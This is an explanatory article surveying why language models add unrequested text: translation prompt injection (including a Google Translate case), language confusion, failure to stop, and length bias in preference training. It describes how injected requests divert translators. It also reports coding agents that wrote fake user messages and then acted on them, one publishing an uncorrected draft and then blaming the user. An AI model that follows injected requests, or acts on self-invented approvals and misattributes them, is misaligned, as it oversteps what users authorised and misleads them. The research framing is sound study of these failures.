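Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone deliberately writes text to redirect a model. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested it on the systems in WMT 2024 with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The systems had to translate each question on its own and again with a request to answer it instead. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each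 output was a translation or an answer, and also checked whether it ended in a question mark, as a translated question should.

| System type | Plain question: judged an answer | Plain question: no final question mark | Request to answer: judged an answer | Request to answer: no final question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 2% | 46% | 38% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 2% | 26% | 5% |
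| Other architectures | 6% | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| Online translation services | 7% | 0% | 14% | 6% |

The two measures disagree. Nearly all of the online services' outputs for plain questions ended in a question mark, but the judge labeled 7% of them as answers. Few answers end that way, so most of those labels are probably wrong, and the 6% for general-purpose models is probably too high as well. The judge also seems to have overcounted when the source included a request, labeling 26% of the fine-tuned models' outputs as answers although 95% ended in a question mark.

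General-purpose models were clearly the most easily diverted from translating on both measures. The check for question marks is imperfect too, because an output without one may be a poor translation or irrelevant text. Such outputs probably explain the high figures for other architectures, which often failed on plain questions. The comparison still suggests that a question alone rarely diverts a language model from translating, while an explicit request often did in 2024. More elaborate requests also affected the online services: when the source imitated a finished translation followed by a new task, the judge classed 32% of their outputs as answers, against 39% for general-purpose models.

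Ordinary documents contain requests as well. A teacher may want to translate an exam, or a company a manual that addresses the reader directly. The Czech texts in WMT 2025 included school exercises and dialogues that opened with a description of what the user should get from an automated agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless averaged 90.7 out of 100 in human evaluation of Czech-to-German translation, so it probably solved few of the exercises instead of translating them, although the organisers did not test for this specifically.

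The problem appeared in Google Translate in early 2026. Google had moved the service to its Gemini models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. A Tumblr user then posted screenshots of the service answering questions. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces this behavior. The input was a Chinese question asking whether the system thought it was conscious, followed by an English request to answer in parentheses. The service translated the question correctly, then added "(Yes)" instead of translating the request. A user who could not read Chinese might have taken the answer for part of the original.

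These reports show that the failure occurred but not how often. One commenter on the LessWrong post could reproduce it only with automatic language detection on, and another could not reproduce it in any mode on 10 February. Google may have fixed the problem by then, or the service may have used different models for different users. Android Authority reported that the failure seemed to affect only certain languages, that Google had not commented, and that users could switch back to a "Classic" mode.

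### Unrequested translation and changes of language

The reverse error is switching languages when nobody asked for a translation. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor did not count unrequested translations separately, so the closest measurements come from research on language confusion, in which a model fails to keep to the language the user wants.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio et al., 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. The paper distinguishes three levels of language confusion. A model prompted in Arabic might reply entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single English words into Arabic text. In the paper's tests, Llama Instruct and Mistral models had severe confusion in many languages.

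*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) gives formulas for the benchmark's two main scores. Here R stands for every response tested, E_L for those in which one or more lines are in the wrong language, and E_W for those that contain a stray English word or phrase. The word-level score applies only to languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

- Line-level pass rate: |R ∖ E_L| / |R|
- Word-level pass rate: |(R ∖ E_L) ∖ E_W| / |R ∖ E_L|

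Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a line in the wrong language, and 10 of the other 80 contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80% and the word-level pass rate is 87.5%, but only 70 responses are entirely in the right language. The word-level rate is higher than the overall 70% because it excludes the responses that failed the line-level check. Both rates also count each response as either a pass or a fail, so a response with one wrong line counts the same as one with twenty. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* proposes an alternative based on entropy, a measure of how widely something is spread, in this case over different languages.

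Neither pass rate isolates unrequested translations. A complete Arabic answer followed by an English version would fail the line-level test, as would an answer that switched to English halfway through and stayed in English. Only the first gives the reader a full answer in the requested language, though with extra text to delete. A benchmark for out-of-scope generation would need to check whether the foreign-language lines repeat content already in the response.

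*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the benchmark and reports that Llama 3 8B frequently switched language from one line to the next, usually into English. Continuing in English is a different failure from adding an English translation, but in both cases a reader who knows no English cannot use the English text.

More recent models also produced text in the wrong language when asked to translate. Kocmi and colleagues ran language-identification software on the WMT 2025 outputs and flagged a system if the software detected the wrong language in more than 10% of its outputs for a given target language. Serbian in the Latin alphabet had the most flagged systems, with 13, mostly because the software mistook Serbian for closely related languages such as Croatian. It identified the same outputs correctly once the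 researchers had converted them to Cyrillic. The outputs of the six systems flagged for Marathi did contain a good deal of Hindi. Some smaller models, including Command R7B and EuroLLM 9B, copied long stretches of the English source into their translations.

The most serious cases involved languages with a better-resourced neighbour. Systems often wrote Swahili when the organisers had asked for Maasai, and Modern Standard Arabic when they had asked for Egyptian Arabic. Automatic scoring may not detect this. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Egyptian Arabic on automatic scores, but human annotators gave it an average of 3.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Its developers had used automatic scores as a training signal, which may have inflated its automatic ranking in general. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same system scored 78.7 for Italian and tied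 for first place. It probably produced fluent Arabic of the wrong variety.

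## Why a model continues after the task is done

Counts and audits show what models add to their outputs, but not why. Models invent continuations because they do not always produce the stop token when the task is done.

### From a simplified sentence to an invented one

Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues describe how this happens in a system that simplifies an abstract one sentence at a time. The model receives each sentence without the ones around it. It may split that sentence into two or three shorter ones, so the first full stop in the output isn't necessarily the end of the task. Once the output covers the whole source sentence, the model should produce the stop token. But the text so far reads like part of an abstract, and abstracts usually continue, so a typical next sentence also has some probability. The real next sentence isn't in the input, so if the model continues, it writes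 one that is coherent and believable but has no basis in the source.

The image-enlargement output fits this account. In real abstracts, a sentence announcing an evaluation is often followed by the results, which may be why the system added that the results were inconclusive. The invented sentences also appear throughout the output, as we would expect if the system had processed each source sentence separately and kept writing after several of them. When a model receives a whole abstract at once, any added text is more likely to come at the end.

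Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. One could test it directly by having the model simplify the same sentences with and without the rest of the abstract in the prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should invent text less often when the prompt includes the real next sentence, although it might then simplify that sentence too.

### The arithmetic of stopping

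Suppose that a model has finished its simplification, and that from then on it produces the stop token with probability s at each sentence end. The probability that it adds at least k sentences is

P(at least k extra sentences) = (1 − s)ᵏ

If the probability of stopping at each sentence end once the task is done is s = 0.96, the model adds at least one sentence with probability 0.04 and at least two with probability 0.0016, or in about 400 and 16 of every 10,000 outputs. This value is realistic for a system without safeguards, since one entry in the 2025 SimpleText task continued past the task for about 4% of its source sentences.

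The formula assumes that the chance of stopping is the same for every input and does not depend on what the model has already added. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs if either assumption is wrong.

| Stop probability after the task is done | At least one extra sentence | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 for every input, at every sentence end | 400 | 16 |
| 0.99 for nine inputs in ten, 0.69 for the tenth | 400 | 97 |
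| 0.96 at first, but 0.50 after each extra sentence | 400 | 200 |

The same number of outputs have an addition in each case, so that number can't show how long the additions are likely to be.

Whether a model continues also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a model that gave the stop token a probability of 0.96 after every finished task would never add anything. Extra sentences would appear only for inputs where another token was more probable than the stop token, and they would reappear each time those inputs were run.

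A high stop probability is useful only after the task is done. If a simplification needs three sentences, the model has to pass two sentence ends without stopping, and a stop probability of 0.05 at each would cut off almost 10% of outputs. A model therefore has to distinguish finished from unfinished text.

### What the decision to stop depends on

A model can hold information about where a text may end without having learned to stop there. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks on strings of nested brackets, which can end only when every bracket is closed. The training strings ended with a stop token for some networks but not for others. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from the networks' internal states where a string could end. For strings of lengths used in training, its median accuracy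 was 100% for both kinds of network.

Training with stop tokens also made networks worse at handling long strings. On strings ten times longer than those in training, these networks scored 0.60 to 0.68 on a test of choosing the right closing bracket, while networks trained without stop tokens scored 0.86 to 0.98. The internal states of the networks trained with stop tokens had come to track position in the string, apparently because predicting the end involves something like counting. A model that decides when to stop partly by length will tend to stop where its training examples did, whether or not the task is complete. The effect was less consistent in German–English translation than in the artificial tasks.

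Content also affects when a model stops, at least in models that describe images. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, studied LLaVA-1.5. The model assigned a noticeable probability to stopping mainly after full stops, and this probability rose as the description grew. To separate content from length, the researchers altered what the model could see while keeping the number of tokens before the decision the same. When they covered the image with noise, which left less to describe, the stop probability rose. When they attached a second image or hid the first 30 tokens of the description, the probability fell. The model seems to compare its description with what is visible in the image. If simplification models compare their output with the source in the same way, they should rarely add several sentences in a row.

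Training can weaken a model's ability to stop when it should. In standard training, a model is penalized for any probability it gives to a token other than the one in the example. Whenever an example continues after a full stop, the model learns to stop less readily there, even if it has nothing accurate left to add. Yue and colleagues changed the penalty so that it included the stop token only where an example ended. After brief further training, the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The descriptions were also about a quarter shorter and mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. Models trained to simplify text may also learn to run on, because plain-language summaries written by people often contain background that the source lacks.

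### Models without instruction tuning

Base models have the most obvious difficulty stopping. In the model card for *Phi-2*, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, Microsoft warns that the model often produces "irrelevant or extra text" after its first answer. Microsoft attributes this to training data that consisted mainly of textbooks. Textbooks tend to follow one explanation or exercise with another, but every base model has learned from text that continues, so the textbooks probably affect what the extra text looks like more than whether it appears.

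In *Irrelevant text generation while prompting* (2024), a post on the model's discussion page, a user reports extra text under both greedy decoding and random sampling and asks whether the 500-token limit caused it. The limit can't have caused the extra text, because it only cuts text off. A lower limit would have hidden the problem but might also have cut answers short.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a model given a request for a tiramisu recipe should not continue with a request for a cake recipe, but that a base model treats the first request only as a pattern to extend. The base model can already match answers to requests, but it lacks a tendency to write an answer rather than some other kind of text. Before any instruction tuning, Llama 2 7B gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to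 some other instruction in 80.4% of comparisons, compared with 77.4% after tuning.

The researchers then tried to supply this tendency with three hand-written rules and no training. Each rule gives scores to certain tokens, and the total score r(w, x) for a token w after the text x changes its probability as follows:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x))

The first rule steadily raises the stop token's score as the response gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens, and the third penalises tokens that have already appeared. For example, if the base model gives the stop token a probability of 0.20, a score of 3 for that token and none for the others raises its probability to 0.83.

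A language model compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with all three. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the stop rule, compared with 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the changes to 15 tokens. Failure to stop therefore seems to be a major reason why a base model's answers are poor. However, the win rates don't show how many answers contained extra text. The stop rule also doesn't depend on whether the answer is complete.

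Tuning a model on a narrow task can make it add features of that task's outputs to its other answers. Hewitt and colleagues trained one model only on maths word problems, whose solutions end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. The model answered general questions quite sensibly, but usually ended them with four hash signs and a number too.

Newer evidence on base models is less direct. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The base model often went off on tangents, while the trained model kept to the prompt. The training changed much besides when the model stops, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning to stop.

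### Stop tokens lost in training

Developers can also accidentally leave stopping out of a model's training. To train on several examples at once, software pads the shorter ones to equal length with filler tokens, and excludes the filler from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Some setups use the stop token as filler. If the software then ignores every stop token, it also ignores the real one at the end of each response, so the model isn't trained to stop. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) gives this as the reason for choosing a different filler token, but does not measure the effect of using the stop token. A model that could already stop might keep the ability through such training, but a base model has little of it to begin with.

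Including all the filler in the loss causes the opposite problem, answers that end too early, in diffusion language models. These models start with a blank response and fill in its positions in varying order instead of left to right. *BackPlay* (2026) reports the problem in LLaDA 8B, trained on examples padded with stop tokens to a length of 1,024. Most of the tokens the model had to predict were stop tokens, so it learned to predict them too readily. Training it to predict only the first 16 stop tokens after each response solved the problem. *VoidPadding* (2026) shows that stop tokens at the far end of a blank response can spread leftwards into the space for the answer. Blocking attention to the stop tokens already in place stopped the spread, and the model answered correctly. The paper proposes a separate token for filler, so that the stop token marks only the end of the response.

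Ordinary models can also stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews work on translation systems that give too much probability to short outputs, and on image-description models that keep writing after they have covered everything relevant.

### Chat templates and worked examples

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer within one chat template. If the software later uses another, the model may not treat the input as a prompt to answer. The software may also check for a different stop token from the one the model learned. The model then ends its turn correctly, but the software doesn't detect this and keeps requesting more tokens.

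Controlled comparisons of right and wrong templates are hard to find. A commenter replying to Young on LessWrong (*Edward James Young's Shortform*) argues that a model given a conversation without its markers has nothing to indicate whose words come next. It might well continue the user's side, which the commenter reports having seen many times in base models. Hewitt and colleagues found that meaningful labels for the two speakers worked no better than arbitrary ones such as A and B. The wording of the markers therefore matters little, and it is presumably more important that the layout in use matches the one in training.

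Worked examples in a prompt can either prevent extra text or cause it. They can show the model where an answer ends, as in the translation study where ten examples almost eliminated extra text. But they also set up a pattern. If a prompt gives three source texts, each followed by its simplification, and then a fourth text to simplify, the model may continue the pattern by inventing a fifth. The outputs that SimpleText's annotators labelled as prompt misalignment look like this kind of continuation.

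Even without worked examples, a prompt's layout can lead a model to generate another request and response. Hewitt and colleagues had to make their base model much less likely to produce a left angle bracket, because the model tended to repeat the markers around the request. One of the formats that Microsoft recommends for Phi-2 is a dialogue between Alice and Bob, in which the model writes Bob's lines. After Bob's line, the obvious continuation is a reply from Alice. It is unclear how often worked examples cause an extra exchange in practice. They may well make one more likely while suppressing comments.

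### How often output runs to extreme lengths

Failures to stop can be too rare for ordinary testing to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability that a response reaches 20,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. They tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

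Their method estimates a small probability by multiplying larger ones. They first ran 1,000 random prompts and found the length that the longest tenth of responses exceeded. They then generated variations on the prompts behind those responses, kept only the variations whose responses also exceeded that length, and found the new cut-off for the longest tenth. Repeating this step gave cut-offs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method took 3,700 responses, whereas direct sampling would have needed many thousands for a comparable estimate.

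The researchers generated the prompts with a smaller "surrogate" model. They drew random points in the space where that model represents tokens, took the nearest token to each point, and joined 40 of these tokens into a string. One set of prompts used Qwen3 0.6B as the surrogate. For the open-weight models, they made a second set using either the tested model itself or, for Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5, another small Qwen model.

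| Model | Reached 20,000 tokens, Qwen3 0.6B prompts | Reached 20,000 tokens, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.0% | 35.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
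| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | not tested |

These figures don't describe ordinary use, as Eshra and colleagues emphasise. The prompts were mostly unreadable mixtures of scripts with no clear request, so there was no task to finish. The estimates also depended heavily on the choice of prompts, with Nemotron Nano's rising about sixtyfold from one set to the other. The smaller estimates are rough as well. Qwen3 14B's estimated chance of reaching 32,768 tokens is 0.76%, about twice its estimated chance of reaching 20,000, although a response can't reach 32,768 tokens without first reaching 20,000.

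The study also measures only how long responses are, not whether their content is relevant. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses contained only hidden reasoning, so there was no extra text for a reader to delete. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the first set. If none of the blocked prompts could have produced a long response, the rate of long responses among the prompts that reached the model was closer to 1 in 800.

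The results are still useful for checking the independence assumption. With OLMo 3's own prompts, about 10% of responses exceeded 479 tokens and 1% exceeded 992. Nearly 40% of those that passed 992 tokens reached 20,000. If the chance of stopping at each token had stayed constant, every further 500 tokens or so would have reduced the number of unfinished responses tenfold, and practically none would have reached 20,000. Responses to these prompts that run past their natural end often continue until the software cuts them off.

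Repetition probably explains much of this. Once text begins to repeat, further repetition becomes likely, and the greedy decoding used for the open-weight models prevents them from leaving the loop by chance. One DeepSeek response contained the sentence "I think I need to stop here" and then continued for about 18,000 tokens. In another response, Qwen3.5 drafted a request for clarification, labelled it final, and then repeatedly revised and relabelled it. Only the stop token ends a response, so writing about stopping does not end it. But nobody has shown that a model that adds one invented sentence to a simplification is at similar risk of running on indefinitely.

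### When the model writes the user's turn

Not every long response was repetitive. About 240 tokens into one answer, Mistral 7B wrote what reads like a user's message, thanking the other party for their response and asking for an overview of US history. The model then wrote a reply agreeing to provide one and continued the invented exchange for almost 19,700 more tokens, up to the limit. It had evidently started the next turn without producing the stop token that should have ended its own. Eshra and colleagues point out that a familiar task gives a model something to continue, which the unreadable prompt did not.

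In 2026, users reported similar behaviour in coding agents, where an invented message can have practical consequences. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a case in which Dwyer asked Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst typos. The agent listed them, then wrote that they were all intentional and that it should deploy the article, and published the draft uncorrected. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that Dwyer had written the message.

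Young saw the agent write itself messages that began with "Human:" between checks while it monitored training runs on its own. Some of the messages told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it complied. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor describes a fake message with a date, time and query tag, in which the supposed user picked option B. The agent then acted on that choice.

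The cause is disputed. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blames the harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts, for labelling the model's own text as the user's. Dwyer also notes that readers had seen similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT, often when a conversation was close to the maximum length the model could handle. The commenter on Young's post suspects that the model misread or garbled the markers between turns. The plain-text "Human:" label in two of the reports suggests that the model wrote those messages itself, since a harness that only mislabelled existing text would be unlikely to add it. A log of the model's exact input and output tokens would settle the question, but none of these reports includes one.

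## Why assistants add comments, explanations and closing questions

Failure to stop explains invented sentences and imaginary user messages, but assistants also add text when they stop correctly. A chatbot may answer a question, explain the answer and offer to do more before ending its turn. The model learned to include this extra text in its responses, and much of that learning probably happened in preference training.

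### How a slight preference for length grows

Length bias is the tendency of raters to prefer the longer of two equally good responses. Even a weak bias can change a model's behaviour.

Preference training often has two steps. Developers first collect raters' choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives every response a score R. The usual assumption is that raters choose response A over response B with a probability that depends on the difference between their scores:

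P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis, is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

where y is a response to the prompt x. Hewitt and colleagues' rules for base models had the same form, but they changed the scores of single tokens, whereas here the score belongs to the whole response.

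Suppose a closing remark raises a response's score by 0.3, so raters choose the version with the remark in about 57% of comparisons. If the original model added such a remark 4% of the time and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from that model, is 0.1, the trained model would in theory add it 46% of the time. With β at 0.04, the figure is 99%. Real training stops short of this theoretical result, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can make a rare behavior common.

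### The experiments of 2023

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in Llama models with 7 billion parameters, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to general questions, and Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains artificial dialogues in which the worse response came from a model prompted to be unhelpful.

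| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, for responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the untrained starting point, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
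| Win rate against the same starting point, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first two rows show that the bias grew before the language model's own training began. Raters preferred the longer response only slightly more often than not, but the reward models' scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the examples the reward models learned easily, which were mostly pairs where raters had preferred the longer response. The reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in most other pairs.

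To find out how much of the improvement was due to length, the researchers sorted outputs into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the improvement remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close a response was to a target length. Models trained on this formula won about as often as those trained on the learned rewards.

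Language models judged these comparisons, however, and may have favoured longer responses. Training only for length also changed more than length. On WebGPT, it produced responses averaging 118 tokens, which won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour kept the model from simply padding its answers, so it learned to write more descriptive ones.

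The size of the effect depended on the model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained three models of similar size with ordinary reward models. On one set of dialogue prompts, responses from the model based on Alpaca became 34% longer, while those from BLOOMZ became only 2% longer. The researchers also trained a model to summarise, a narrow task like simplification. Its summaries were more than four times as long when training didn't penalise moving away from the original behaviour, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones in 58% of comparisons. In another example, a model trained too hard on its reward broke down and began generating a conversation with itself, which shows that preference training can also damage a model's ability to stop.

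Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers because the models cost less. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts. When the answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with people's in a public dialogue dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer response, but often disagreed with those who had preferred the shorter one. People in this dataset also tended to favour longer responses, but GPT-4 did so more strongly.

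### Newer raters and reward models

Some later work confirms the early findings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes training runs from 2025 in which two methods pushed responses close to the maximum length the model could generate. *AudioJudge* (2025) extends the finding to models that rate spoken responses. When people had rated two responses as equally good, every model tested tended to choose the longer one. Such ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias did not change the systems' overall ranking.

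By 2026 the bias was no longer uniform. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models 50 pairs of responses in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased rater was supposed to declare a tie. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

| Rater | Score for length |
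|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score reflects a margin of only six pairs, so its preference for brevity is uncertain. It may also not be a bias, because a reader could reasonably prefer the version without padding. In 25 further pairs, Soumik had truncated the shorter response. All five models preferred the complete response at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing content.

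Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five models strongly preferred text with headings, lists and other Markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A model trained on such ratings could learn to add headings and bullet points to a one-line answer even if the raters were neutral about length.

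Reward models have changed too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. For each problem they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words), then checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer ones were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

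These newer reward models would discourage long explanations, at least in maths. Length bias may therefore explain the habits of assistants from 2023 and 2024 better than those of the latest ones. But large developers may use reward models that differ from the public ones, and the results for maths may not apply to ordinary conversation.

Length bias also poorly explains why assistants add expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, even though the answer was longer. They tested only doubt about the answer itself, so reward models might score a general warning, such as advice to see a doctor, differently.

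Penalizing length during training can make a model less accurate, which suggests that extra text is not always mere padding. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated the training four times at each of three settings. Between no penalty and the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

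Training without the length penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, and that the model then raises its reward by sounding confident. This would explain the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen because a small model needs some of the lost words to work out an answer.

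### More words when the model is unsure

Models may also write more when they are uncertain of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They gave 14 models up to 2,359 questions from five datasets. Some questions asked for a fact from a long text, such as a research paper or a film script, and others came from exams. Each correct answer had at most three words, and the prompt asked for a response "as concisely as possible". The researchers counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

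Every model gave verbose responses on every dataset. Llama 3 70B did so least often, averaging 13.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%, ranging from 15.0% on exam questions to 50.4% on questions about books and film scripts. Mistral 7B averaged about 54% (the paper reports 74%, which doesn't match its figures for the five datasets).

The extra words took several forms. One model was asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items and replied that it was very large. Another was asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear and answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit"; the correct answer was bunny costumes. A third was asked who had run the fastest 40-yard dash in American football's NFL and gave the wrong player, along with his time. Only the added time is clearly out of scope. The first response doesn't give the number requested, and the second lists several possible answers, which raises the chance that one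 is right.

Verbose responses were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained, and verbose responses scored about 12 percentage points lower on average. Extra words can't lower this score, so the gap is not a penalty for length. The gap was widest for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, where concise responses scored 56% and verbose ones 28%.

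For four of the models, the researchers also estimated uncertainty, either from token probabilities or from how much repeated responses to the same question varied. Longer responses were more uncertain in all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model is uncertain, its probability is spread over many possible first words, so no informative word stands out. The model then starts with a safe opening, such as a repetition of the question, which usually can't end a sentence, so it has to keep writing.

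This mechanism is plausible, but the study only shows that uncertainty, error and length occur together. A hard question could cause all three. A stronger test would ask the same question with and without the passage that contains the answer, so that only the information available to the model changed. The study also counts even a correct four-token answer as verbose, so its results do little to explain why an assistant adds whole paragraphs.

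### Excess length on simple questions

Uncertainty can't explain why an assistant writes a paragraph on Jupiter when someone asks for the largest planet in the solar system. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench to measure this kind of excess. It has 304 English prompts for which a very short answer is enough:

- 60 empty or ambiguous inputs, such as "help" or a row of dots, which call for a brief question or acknowledgement
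- 126 factual questions with one short, stable answer
- 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that they considered correct and clear. If B is its length in characters and L is the length of the model's response, then

excess length = max(0, L − B)

One prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the minimal answer is "0". A sample response gives 0 °C, adds the Fahrenheit equivalent and the standard pressure, and then notes that impurities or changes in pressure can shift the freezing point. It has 147 characters, so its excess length is 147 − 1 = 146. A model that answered "0°C" would have an excess of 3, even though most people would consider the unit part of a good answer. (For nearly the same question, the paper elsewhere gives "0°C" as the minimal answer.)

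A model's overall index is the average of its median excess in the three categories. The researchers tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Index | Ambiguous inputs | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
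| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the successor to the first ChatGPT model, had the lowest index of all, but there is only weak evidence that newer models are more verbose. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. If there were no link, a correlation at least this large would still appear by chance more than one time in ten. Changes between models can also differ by category. GPT-5.2 added far less text to code than GPT-4o did, but over three times as much in response to ambiguous inputs.

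The wide spread between models shows that greater ability does not have to bring excess length. GPT-5 usually answered factual questions with fewer than ten extra characters. Borisov and colleagues conclude that training after the base model stage largely determines how much an assistant adds. This is reasonable, but they did not compare versions of the same model trained in different ways. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the table.

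YapBench measures the length of a response, not its relevance. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation. Without that explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might think the answer was wrong. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then wrongly claimed that Pluto, at 2,377 km, has a larger diameter. YapBench treats both additions as excess, though the first supports the answer and the second introduces an error.

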